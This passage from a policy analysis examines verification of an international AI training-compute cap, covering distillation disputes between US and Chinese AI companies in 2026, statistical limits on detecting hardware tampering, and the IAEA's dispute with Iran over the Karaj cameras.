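| Explanation | What else the monitor should find | Test that would help separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Secret training | chips, power use or staff time missing from the declarations | rerun parts of the declared training and see whether they lead to the same model |
| Better algorithms | a new method that beats the old one on the same data and chips | train two models, one with each method |
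| Distillation | bulk queries to the stronger model, and similar phrasing and mistakes | check the stronger model's logs, or retrain without the suspect data |
| More inference compute | scores that rise with the length or number of attempts | give both models the same budget |
| Published weights | the same layer sizes and similar parameter values as a public model | compare the parameters directly |
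| Leaked tests | high scores on old questions and lower ones on new questions of equal difficulty | write new questions |

A monitor would sensibly start by writing new questions, fixing the budget and comparing parameters, because these require only the finished model. The budget can matter a great deal. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed an attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, and the attacker can tell when one has worked, 22 attempts give a 90 percent chance of at least one success. A buyer with enough chips to run that many attempts could therefore get reliable results even though the model usually fails.

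It can be easy to prove that a model was built on published weights once someone knows where to look. In March 2026 the American company Cursor launched Composer 2 as its own model. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) recounts how developers then found the label "kimi-k2p5-rl" in the service's responses and Cursor admitted that it had started from Moonshot's openly published Kimi K2.5. Cursor said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from that base. A monitor who knew only about Cursor's own chips could not have accounted for that quarter, even though nobody had hidden a data center.

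Distillation and secret training are harder to confirm. The best records of distillation belong to the company whose model the developer queried, which is usually a competitor in the accusing country. A secret run leaves nothing in the finished model to distinguish it from a declared one. Without evidence from chips, power or people, the monitor could infer a secret run only by ruling out the other explanations, several of which may be partly true at once.

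### Effective compute and a factor of five

Analysts often express a model's capability as effective compute:

*effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency*

Physical compute is the number of operations the chips performed. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much capability each operation produces, compared with a reference method. If a new method needs half as many operations to reach the same performance, its efficiency is 2.

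Suppose a company trained a model last year with 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Its new model performs as well as last year's method would have with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so its effective compute appears to have grown tenfold. The company's declared hardware has doubled. If it used the chips for as long and as efficiently as before, it trained the new model with 10^24 FLOP, the level above which the MIRI draft bans training. The extra hardware would then explain a factor of two, and better algorithms or something else would have to explain the remaining factor of five.

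A fivefold improvement in one year is near the top of the range estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper analyzed models published between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement a year, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3. The MIRI draft's threefold figure is close to the central estimate.

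| Improvement in algorithms over the year | Compute the new model would have needed | Excess over the declared 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 2.8-fold | 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 5.3-fold | 9.4 × 10^23 FLOP | none |

A suspicious government could use the middle row alone to claim that its rival had exceeded the cap by almost 80 percent, but the company could cite the bottom row, which is within the same published range.

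The range is also too narrow for this purpose, because it describes uncertainty about the whole field's average pace over a decade, and a single company in a single year may do much better or worse. Suppose honest companies typically differ from the average by a factor of two in either direction, and the monitor's estimate of effective compute is typically off by a factor of 1.5. (Both figures are illustrative, and each represents one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale.) About one honest company in four would then show an unexplained factor of five or more.

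A company that had secretly tripled its training compute would be about as likely to show a fivefold gain as an honest one. The likelihood ratio is 1.03, so a monitor that put the chance of cheating at 1 percent before seeing the gain should still put it at about 1 percent. To keep false alarms to 5 percent of honest companies, the monitor would have to ignore any gain below about elevenfold, and it would then miss almost two-thirds of the companies that had tripled their compute.

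The benefit of a new method can also depend on the size of the model. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) could account for less than a hundredfold of this by combining improvements measured at small scale. Most of the gain it could explain came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the earlier design grows with the amount of compute. To save money, a monitor might check a company's new method by training two small models. If the method showed little benefit in that test but a large one in the real run, the monitor would wrongly conclude that the company was hiding compute.

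Past rates of progress may also be a poor guide if AI speeds up research. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, already claims its M2.7 model helped with its own training.

Finally, the tenfold gain and the doubling of training compute, which together give the factor of five, could both be wrong. A leaked test or a larger inference budget could have produced part of the gain. Training compute could also have more than doubled, even if the hardware only doubled. If the company spent 10 percent of its chip time on the final run last year and 25 percent this year, this year's run used five times as much compute. That would leave only a factor of two to explain, which is well within the normal pace of progress. In that case, the company would have exceeded a cap of 10^24 FLOP but complied with an agreement that limited only the number of chips.

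### The distillation dispute of 2026

Distillation can look like an improvement in algorithms because a developer gets more capability from each operation on its own chips. But part of the computation took place on someone else's chips, and a treaty would have to settle whether to count it. Distillation was also the explanation that the United States and China argued over for most of 2026.

The suspicion dates back to at least 2025, when a House committee concluded it was "highly likely" that the Chinese company DeepSeek had unlawfully distilled OpenAI's models to make its reasoning model R1 (quoted in Mahmood, 2026). In February 2026, OpenAI sent the same committee a memo with more detail. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*, OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had used third-party routers to hide where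 their requests came from, and that the employees had written code to collect the models' outputs automatically.

On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of sending more than 16 million exchanges to its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell access.

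Anthropic based these attributions on internet addresses, technical details of the requests and information from other companies. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and matched details of the Moonshot requests to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. This is good evidence, and several parts of it are hard to explain innocently. But outsiders cannot check it, because the logs are private. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and it used the report to argue for export controls on chips. One proxy network mixed the suspect traffic with other customers' requests, which makes individual exchanges harder to attribute.

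The White House took up the accusation on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a memorandum of "industrial-scale campaigns" by entities mainly based in China. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that this came weeks before Trump's trip to Beijing. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander". The State Department nevertheless told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, in a cable that, according to TechRadar, named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

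Fudan University, in Shanghai, published a longer reply in May. The reply argues that training on other models' outputs is common, citing Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna as American examples. It also argues that distillation cannot replace the innovations behind Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's more efficient ways of handling long texts, and that American companies want to protect the return on expensive training runs. The first argument bears on whether distillation is wrong, but does not address Anthropic's account records. The argument about innovation is more useful to a monitor. A company cannot copy a model's internal design from its answers, so distillation alone does not explain why DeepSeek's models are cheap to run. Distillation could still explain how the models learned to solve certain kinds of problems.

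According to Lawfare, Anthropic told US lawmakers in June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, calling the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic later accused SenseTime as well.

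### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Within days, Kratsios accused the company of distilling Fable, the most capable model that Anthropic sells to the public, and of using advanced Nvidia chips that the United States does not allow it to buy. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that the Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's outputs.

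Kratsios's two accusations may both be true, but they are competing explanations of the model's performance. The more compute Moonshot had, the less help it needed from Fable to reach the same level. If the model's quality was the main evidence for one accusation, proof of the other would weaken the case for it.

The timing also makes it unclear how much Fable contributed. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, only five weeks before Kimi K3 appeared. That is long enough to collect Fable's answers and fine-tune a nearly finished model on them, but Moonshot must have done most of K3's training earlier.

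The British and American testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published their results on 23 July. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent. GLM-5.2, until then the strongest openly published model on such tasks, scored 24 percent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the leading American models' average as 76 percent. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers made no finding about distillation.

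The Decoder nevertheless saw support for the accusation in the scores. Anthropic's safeguards block requests for advanced hacking, so a model trained on Claude's answers should be good at ordinary programming and weak at attacks, as Kimi K3 was. This reasoning is plausible, but the scores could have other explanations. Moonshot may have spent its effort on skills that customers pay for. The testers had also switched off the American models' safeguards and used a small set of tests. CNAS, which is convinced that distillation is a serious threat, says that distillation and ordinary business priorities explain an earlier pattern in Chinese models' scores equally well. It adds that analysts cannot tell the two apart without the developer's own model and data.

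### The September accusations

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which accused six companies of industrial-scale distillation and called it the core of their development strategy. It said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of Fable 5 data. Whether a state is legally responsible for its companies' actions is a separate question.

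The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven companies and gave much larger counts than in February.

| Company | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | 151 million exchanges, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not accused | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
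| Xiaomi | not accused | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count |
| SenseTime | not accused | no count |

The details only loosely fit the agencies' claim about Kimi K3. In the ten-day sample that Anthropic describes, the vast majority of Moonshot's requests went to Opus, an older and less capable line of models than Fable. Anthropic does describe an attempt to distill Fable, but by Zhipu, which gave up and switched to Opus and another American company's model. Anthropic may have further evidence that it shared only with the government.

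OpenAI also changed its position. On 30 September, ten weeks after Brockman's caution, it accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

### How much capability the queries produced

There is strong evidence that Chinese companies queried American models on a large scale. Two competing companies reported it independently, and their accounts contain details that would be hard to invent or get wrong. It is much less clear how much better the Chinese models became as a result.

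The number of exchanges is a poor measure of training data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and passed off the answers as Kimi's. It saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but the rest may have served only to give customers better answers. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. SenseTime, by contrast, bought transcripts from resellers, so it obtained data that would not appear in a count of its own queries.

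Tokens are a better measure than exchanges, though outsiders have to estimate them. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges in the February report contained between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. It compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that DeepSeek is thought to have used to train R1. A third of Lambert's total would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or about 8 to 21 times the R1 figure, not larger "by orders of magnitude" as CNAS says. DeepSeek's own share was far below a third. If its 150,000 exchanges were of average length, they contained 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 examples.

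A small amount of data can still have a large effect. In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek reported training a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The model then solved 72.6 percent of the problems on a hard mathematics competition. The same model reached only 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning, without R1's examples. The dispute otherwise lacks controlled comparisons like this one. But the model was fairly small and R1 was much stronger, so a developer whose model is already close to Claude would probably gain less. Anthropic says its research found "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than the companies collected, but it published no figures.

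Measuring how much distillation improved a model like Kimi K3 would require training it twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS explains that this would take Moonshot's base model, its private data and the outputs it collected, none of which analysts have, as well as training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS therefore relies partly on the companies' behavior, since they probably would not go to the trouble of collecting outputs that did not help. This behavior is fair evidence that they found the data useful, but it does not help a monitor decide whether distillation accounts for a factor of five or 1.2.

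A company that did not distill might serve as a comparison. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted that this would slow their progress (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). But ByteDance also differs from Moonshot and DeepSeek in its chips, staff and products, so comparing their models would not isolate the effect of distillation.

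### Looking for the teacher in the student's answers

A monitor without access to the teacher's logs could look for traces of the teacher in the student's writing. The best-known sign is a student model that calls itself ChatGPT or Claude. This is weak evidence, because the internet contains a lot of chatbot text and any developer that collects web pages will pick some up.

Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, tried to make the idea more systematic. They used prompts designed to make models contradict themselves about who made them, and measured how closely the models' answers resembled those of a reference model. Most well-known models showed high levels of distillation. The exceptions were Claude, Google's Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao, and Doubao's result fits the report of ByteDance's ban. But because the test flags most of the industry,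 a positive result would be weak evidence about any one company.

*Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa et al., 2025) tested whether a student model's teacher model could be identified from a short list of candidates. Shared words and phrases were unreliable evidence, but grammatical patterns, such as a habit of putting two adjectives before a noun, worked better. The method assumes that the real teacher is on the list, which is a problem if a developer has used several.

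The teacher's owner can also plant a trace in advance with a watermark, which slightly biases the teacher's choice of words in a pattern that only the owner can detect. Sander and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, found that a student trained on watermarked text inherits some of the bias. They could detect it with high confidence even when only 5 percent of the training text was watermarked. Of the three methods, this is the most promising for a treaty, because the owner can calculate the chance of a false match. A match would still show only that the text reached the student, since the developer might have bought it from a reseller or found it on a public website.

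All three methods work only if the student learned from the teacher's own words, so a developer could defeat them by having another model rewrite the text. They would also miss some uses of a teacher. Anthropic reported in February, for example, that DeepSeek had asked Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. A student can learn from its own answers and Claude's scores without training on any text that Claude wrote.

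### Disputes over training costs

A surprisingly cheap model raises the same question as a surprisingly good one. DeepSeek's reported cost of about $6 million caused alarm in Washington in January 2025, when R1 seemed to match OpenAI's best reasoning model. People compared it to the launch of Sputnik, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. The figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model underlying R1. DeepSeek said that training V3 had taken 2.788 million GPU hours on the H800, a version of the H100 chip that Nvidia made for China. It assumed a price of $2 per GPU hour, which brought the total to $5.6 million.

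An outsider can check whether this is physically plausible. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

*6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP*

At peak speed, the chips could have performed about 10^25 FLOP in the stated time, so they must have run at about 33 percent utilization, which is ordinary. The claim is consistent with V3's published size and data, but confirming it would require the training records.

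The dispute is mostly about what the $5.6 million leaves out. DeepSeek stated in its report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Final training runs made up roughly 10 to 23 percent of other developers' research compute spending, according to Denain and Wu. If DeepSeek's share was similar, it spent between $24 million and $56 million on research compute, plus salaries.

NSA, CISA and FBI have another objection to the figure, which they call misleading because it omits the true cost of the data that DeepSeek obtained by distillation. At an illustrative $15 per million tokens, however, buying even 10 billion tokens of such data would cost only $150,000. The objection makes more sense if the true cost means what DeepSeek would have had to spend on research without the data, but the agencies do not estimate this.

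The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not come out until August and September 2025. DeepSeek may have distilled them for later versions, but it could not have used them for the model trained for $5.6 million.

The same argument has since come up over Moonshot. In November 2025, CNBC reported that the company had spent $4.6 million training Kimi K2 Thinking. Moonshot replied that this was not an official number, and that the cost was hard to state because so much of it went to research and experiments. The dispute over DeepSeek's newer models also involves the hardware. Just Security reports that in February 2026 a senior American official said the company had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. If so,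 a cost calculated from the chips that DeepSeek admits to owning would be wrong even if the hours were counted accurately.

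## Tampering or malfunction in verification hardware

Disputes over which chips a company owned and how long it ran them would be easier to settle if the chips produced records that outsiders could trust. Engineers have proposed several hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features in or attached to a chip that report or limit how its owner uses it, for this purpose. But some devices in any large fleet will break, and a broken device can look much like a tampered one.

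### What the mechanisms report

A signed usage log records what a chip has run. The chip signs each entry with a secret key the manufacturer built into it, so a monitor can check which chip produced the entry and whether anyone has altered it since. Nvidia's H100 already has such a key and can produce a signed report on its firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that Nvidia designed these features to protect cloud customers' data and that they did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips.

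A compute meter counts a chip's operations. The H100 has counters that could do this, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and they would not satisfy a suspicious rival. The same survey cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop trustworthy meters, and that enough chips would have them four years after that. A program that began now would therefore finish between 2032 and 2034.

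A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a coded message from a trusted server. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is within 300 kilometers of the server. A network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million over several years. According to the survey, software versions of the check should need only ordinary engineering.

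A tamper-evident enclosure is a sealed case that shows whether someone has opened it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose putting a second, smaller chip inside the enclosure to check what the AI chip does. In some designs, the enclosure would respond to an intrusion by erasing the chip's keys or permanently disabling the chip. Simple seals and cameras are already in use, but enclosures strong enough for rival states could take several years to develop.

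| Mechanism | Ordinary faults | What the monitor would see |
|---|---|---|
| Signed usage log | power or network failure, firmware update, chip replaced under warranty | a gap, a signature that fails the check, or an unknown chip |
| Compute meter | reset after a crash, firmware bug, aging chip that often restarts | a total that does not match the declared work |
| Location check | slow network, trusted server offline | a chip that may have moved, or no reply |
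| Tamper-evident enclosure | rough handling in transit, heat, vibration, failed sensor | a broken seal or a dead chip |

Some of these faults do more damage to the evidence than others. A slow network makes a location check less precise, since an extra ten milliseconds means the chip could be up to 1,500 kilometers farther away. The monitor can repeat that check an hour later. But if a false alarm causes an enclosure to erase its keys, the chip becomes unusable, and the erasure may destroy the records that would have explained the failure.

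*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that a treaty needs enclosures that reveal tampering, not impenetrable ones. Even a state with specialist laboratories could not practically alter thousands of chips one by one, and inspectors could look for traces on those it did alter. This standard is realistic, but the monitor must still judge whether traces come from tampering, because repairs and rough handling leave them too.

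Treaty proposals rely more on inspectors than on mechanisms in the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that seven include on-site inspectors, while only four include on-chip mechanisms.

### When an honest recomputation gives different numbers

A monitor could check the contents of a log by rerunning a sample of the declared work. If the operator was honest, the rerun should produce the same numbers, but small differences are common.

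Most of these differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 up to 101. AI chips keep more digits, but they add up thousands of numbers at a time and divide the work among many arithmetic units, so the order of addition affects the last digits.

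That order depends partly on how busy the server is. To save time, servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the software divides up the sums differently for different batch sizes. The same question can therefore produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that the number of other requests in the batch could affect the results, but their content never did. Baker and colleagues describe an exception in some models, which send each piece of text to one of several specialized parts of the network and may choose a different part depending on what else is in the batch.

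A small numerical difference can also change the rest of an answer, because when two words are almost equally likely, a change in the last digit can determine which one the model picks. Cankaya avoided this by making the rerun follow the original wording and comparing the probabilities the model gave to each word. Chatbots also pick words partly at random, but the operator can record the random sequence's starting number, or seed, so that the monitor can repeat it.

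Hardware errors are much rarer. Baker and colleagues cite studies from 2011 and 2015 that found maximum rates of either one or 30 temporary memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation. At those rates, a million chips running for a year, or 8.76 billion hours in total, would have at most about 9 or 260 errors. Those studies are too old to describe current AI chips, but even if errors are now more common, a temporary error should disappear when the monitor runs the work again.

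The monitor must decide how large a difference to accept. In Cankaya's tests, major updates to the software that does the arithmetic changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5 percent. A monitor that did not know which version the operator had used would need to accept differences about that large, so it would also accept any false declaration that changed the values by less.

*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) recommends a separate tolerance for each stage of a job. A stage with a recorded seed needs only a small numerical tolerance for rounding. For a stage that picks words at random, the checker compares the meaning of the answers. The checker can run a stage several times and use the median difference, but extra runs do not make up for a badly chosen tolerance, as the title indicates. If the original job used live data from the internet, the checker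 has to feed the recorded value into the rerun, so the rerun cannot show that the value was genuine.

Better records can reduce the tolerance, often to zero. Cankaya got bit-for-bit identical results by using the same chip model, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work among chips. Two A100s from different cloud companies also matched exactly. Most of these conditions stay fixed while a service is running, so the operator would only have to add the batch size to its records, one number for each forward pass. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four Nvidia chip models on an ordinary processor, so a monitor does not need to own every kind of chip it checks.

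The alternative is software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. An early version reduced the amount of work a chip could do by about 20 percent, although DeepSeek reports very little loss with the software for its V4 model. Baker and colleagues thought the simplest solution was to use whole numbers, which computers can add in any order without rounding. But the only results that Cankaya could not reproduce came from models with parameters stored as whole numbers. The software converted them back to decimals and added them in an unpredictable order. Whole numbers therefore help only if the software uses them throughout the calculation.

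These experiments covered inference on Nvidia chips. For training, Baker and colleagues point to Google DeepMind, which trained its first Gemini models on machines that give repeatable results.

If exact matching works, any mismatch needs an explanation, and the most likely source of innocent mistakes is the operator's records. For example, a technician might install an update on Tuesday but record it on Friday, so the records would show the wrong version for work done in between. The monitor could rerun that work with the new version, and an exact match would show which software the operator had used, but not whether the wrong entry was careless or deliberate.

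### Ten thousand faults a year

Recomputation doesn't help when a device has stopped reporting. If a country has one million monitoring devices, one for each AI chip, and an illustrative 1 percent of them fail each year, there will be 10,000 failures a year, or about 27 a day.

If the devices fail independently, the yearly total will typically vary by only about 100, the square root of 10,000. A monitor that knew the true rate would find 11,000 failures extremely suspicious. But if the true rate were 1.1 percent instead of 1 percent, an honest country would typically have 11,000 failures a year. An error of 10 percent in the assumed rate can therefore hide tampering with 1,000 devices. In 90 days, about 320 H100s can complete one run that the MIRI draft bans, so 1,000 could complete three.

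As with the plutonium accounts, the monitor can detect tampering reliably only if the number of extra failures is at least 3.29 times the standard error.

| Error in the assumed fault rate | Combined standard error | Extra failures reliably detected |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 330 |
| 1% | 140 | 470 |
| 3% | 320 | 1,040 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 3,300 |

Even a monitor that knew the fault rate exactly could therefore barely detect tampering on the scale of one banned run. If its estimate of the rate were off by 10 percent, it could miss tampering with enough chips for ten such runs.

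The monitor therefore needs a trusted baseline, which it could get by running a reference group of the same devices itself, at similar temperatures and workloads. The group would have to be large, because the relative error in a measured fault rate is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures observed. Measuring the rate to within 10 percent would take 100 failures, or 10,000 devices running for a year, while measuring it to within 1 percent would take 10,000 failures, or a million devices, as many as the whole country has. Fault rates also change as devices age, and a new generation of chips could be in wide use before the reference group had produced a reliable rate for it.

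Company data gives only a rough idea of the rate. The interruptions in Meta's 54-day Llama training run amount to about 17 a year for every 100 chips. That is far above 1 percent, but it includes interruptions from any cause, and a monitoring device might fail more or less often than the chip it monitors. Real faults also tend to cluster. A flood in one building could disable 5,000 devices in an afternoon, so yearly totals would vary by much more than 100.

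Using fewer devices would make each failure easier to investigate. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic where a data center connects to the outside world, instead of at each chip or server. With one device at each of 200 sites and the same 1 percent rate, the monitor would have about two failures a year and could send an inspector to both. But each failure would leave a whole data center's connection unrecorded until someone repaired the device.

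### Telling the causes apart

The timing of failures can help a monitor distinguish malfunction from tampering. A bad firmware update should cause failures at many sites soon after they install it. The electricity company's records should confirm a real power cut. An owner who blames a power cut for missing logs will need another explanation if the building's meter shows that the chips kept drawing full power.

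The location of failures also helps to identify their cause. At a site with 10,000 devices and a 1 percent yearly failure rate, about two should fail each week. If 40 fail in one week, the monitor can rule out coincidence, but a broken cooling system remains possible. Aarne and Petrie recommend distributing finished devices to customers at random, so that no one can arrange to receive a compromised batch. This would also help to explain later failures, because a manufacturing defect should then appear at similar rates among all customers, while failures at only one company would suggest a local cause.

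They also recommend that someone other than the manufacturer test every guarantee processor, the small chip that does the checking, and that inspectors examine about one finished device in a thousand in much greater detail. If a batch contained 1,000 compromised devices, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them. Detailed images from these inspections would also give examiners something to compare with a device that fails later.

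Physically examining failed devices could solve much of the problem with the fault rate, because the monitor would not need to know the normal rate. If 1,000 of the 11,000 failed devices in the example had been tampered with, a random sample of 32 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 320 of 10,320 had been tampered with, the monitor would need a sample of about 95 for the same chance. But examiners would have to recognize tampering when they saw it. Even if they mistook only 1 percent of ordinary faults for tampering, a sample of 95 would produce about one false accusation on average.

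This works only if the owner keeps the failed devices. A treaty could require owners to report each failure within, say, two days, store the device under seal and install a replacement. An owner whose device had an ordinary fault would lose little by complying. Throwing the device away would clearly violate the treaty, whatever had caused the failure.

### The cameras at Karaj

In 2021, the IAEA had to investigate damaged equipment without such prompt access. Four of its cameras monitored a workshop at Karaj, Iran, that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. That February, Iran stopped applying the extra monitoring measures in its 2015 nuclear deal. It let the cameras keep recording under a temporary arrangement but would hand over the recordings only if the parties restored the deal.

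Iran removed the cameras after an incident at the site on 23 June, which it called sabotage and blamed on Israel. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), one of a series of reports with that title, records that the agency asked in July and August to check them. Inspectors saw them on 4 September, 73 days after the incident. One camera was destroyed, one was badly damaged and two seemed intact. The destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing, but the inspectors recovered the storage media from the other three.

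Iran's atomic energy organization insisted that "the records were destroyed by sabotage", according to Masterson (2022), in *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*. Tasnim's *Official Rejects IAEA's Account of Camera Memory at Iran's Nuclear Site* gives the same explanation from an unnamed official. When a reporter asked whether the unit could have vanished in the attack, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, replied, "We have doubts about that" (Khera, *UN nuclear chief casts 'doubt' on missing Iran data*, 2021). The IAEA's November 2021 report noted that the camera's remains included no fragments of the missing parts.

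Iran also told the agency that its security authorities were investigating whether "terrorists" had used the cameras to launch the attack. Grossi rejected this as absurd. The agency explained that it checks its cameras on delivery and tracks them afterward, and it offered to let Iranian officials examine them with inspectors present.

Meanwhile the workshop had no cameras. On 12 September, Iran agreed to let inspectors service the agency's equipment. Two weeks later, the IAEA reported that Iran had turned them away from Karaj that day. Iran said the agreement did not cover the workshop, but the agency said the agreement excluded no site. In December the two sides agreed on access. The IAEA said that under the terms it would give Iranian officials a sample camera to study and would install new cameras at Karaj by the end of the month.

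The missing recording is consistent with both accounts, since the explosion could have destroyed the camera's memory or Iran could have removed it to hide something. The lack of fragments makes Iran's account less likely, but Iran had held the remains for 73 days, so inspectors could no longer tell what the attack had left behind. Even a complete recording would have covered only the period before the incident. The next six months without cameras were probably a greater loss, since Masterson cites a Wall Street Journal report that Iran restarted the workshop in August and made parts for more than 170 advanced centrifuges. Iran could have shortened that gap by letting the agency install new cameras, regardless of who had damaged the old ones.

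Grossi hoped that the new cameras would help the agency reconstruct what had happened. But in January 2022, Iran moved production to Esfahan. According to the IAEA's March 2022 report, inspectors set up cameras there, and Iran would still release the recordings only if it returned to the deal. The IAEA reported that in June, after Iran told it to remove the cameras, inspectors took them out of the Esfahan workshops too.

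States would probably be even more suspicious of a rival's devices inside their AI data centers. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could supply its own guarantee processor, and that the system could lock the AI chip if the two disagreed. Neither side would then have to trust the other's device, but a fault in either one could lock the chip. If each processor had a 1 percent yearly fault rate, about 2 percent of chips would lock every year. With a million chips, the monitor would have to explain almost 20,000 failures a year instead of 10,000.

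### Treating unexplained failure as a violation

A treaty could avoid arguments about causes by treating any failure that the owner cannot explain as a violation. The owner controls the building and employs the technicians, so it is in the best position to keep evidence. Under this rule, the owner has good reason to maintain the devices and nothing to gain from staging an accident.

The objection is that this rule would punish accidents. If owners in the example could explain 99 percent of their 10,000 failures, 100 would remain unexplained, and the monitor would find an honest country in violation about twice a week. Governments would soon stop taking these findings seriously, including any that resulted from real tampering. The rule would also let outsiders put a country in violation, as whoever attacked the workshop at Karaj would have done to Iran if Iran's account is true.

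It would be fairer to punish owners only for what they can control, such as failing to report a fault, preserve the broken device or let inspectors replace it. Under this rule, Iran could have blamed the attack for the destroyed camera, but not for the months in which it kept inspectors out. The weakness is that an owner who follows the procedure perfectly could still have caused the failure.

The MIRI draft addresses that risk without requiring anyone to decide who is at fault. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the draft requires hardware to be off where verification cannot give assurance, and monitors keep checking that it stays off. For single chips, this would cost very little. If each of the 10,000 failures kept one chip idle for ten days, about 270 of the country's million chips would be off at any time. A fault in equipment that serves a whole site would be far more expensive. At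 $2 per chip-hour, switching off a data center with 100,000 chips for a week would cost about $34 million, even if its owner had done nothing wrong.

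## Disputes over a measured limit such as missile range or training compute

Even if every chip's log were intact and genuine, the parties to a compute cap could disagree about whether the total exceeded it. Washington and Moscow had two long disputes over limits that were also set as a single number. In the dispute over missile range, they disagreed about what had flown in certain tests. In the dispute over the yield of nuclear explosions, they disagreed about how to convert a measurement into the quantity that the treaty limited.

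### The 9M729 and the 500-kilometer line

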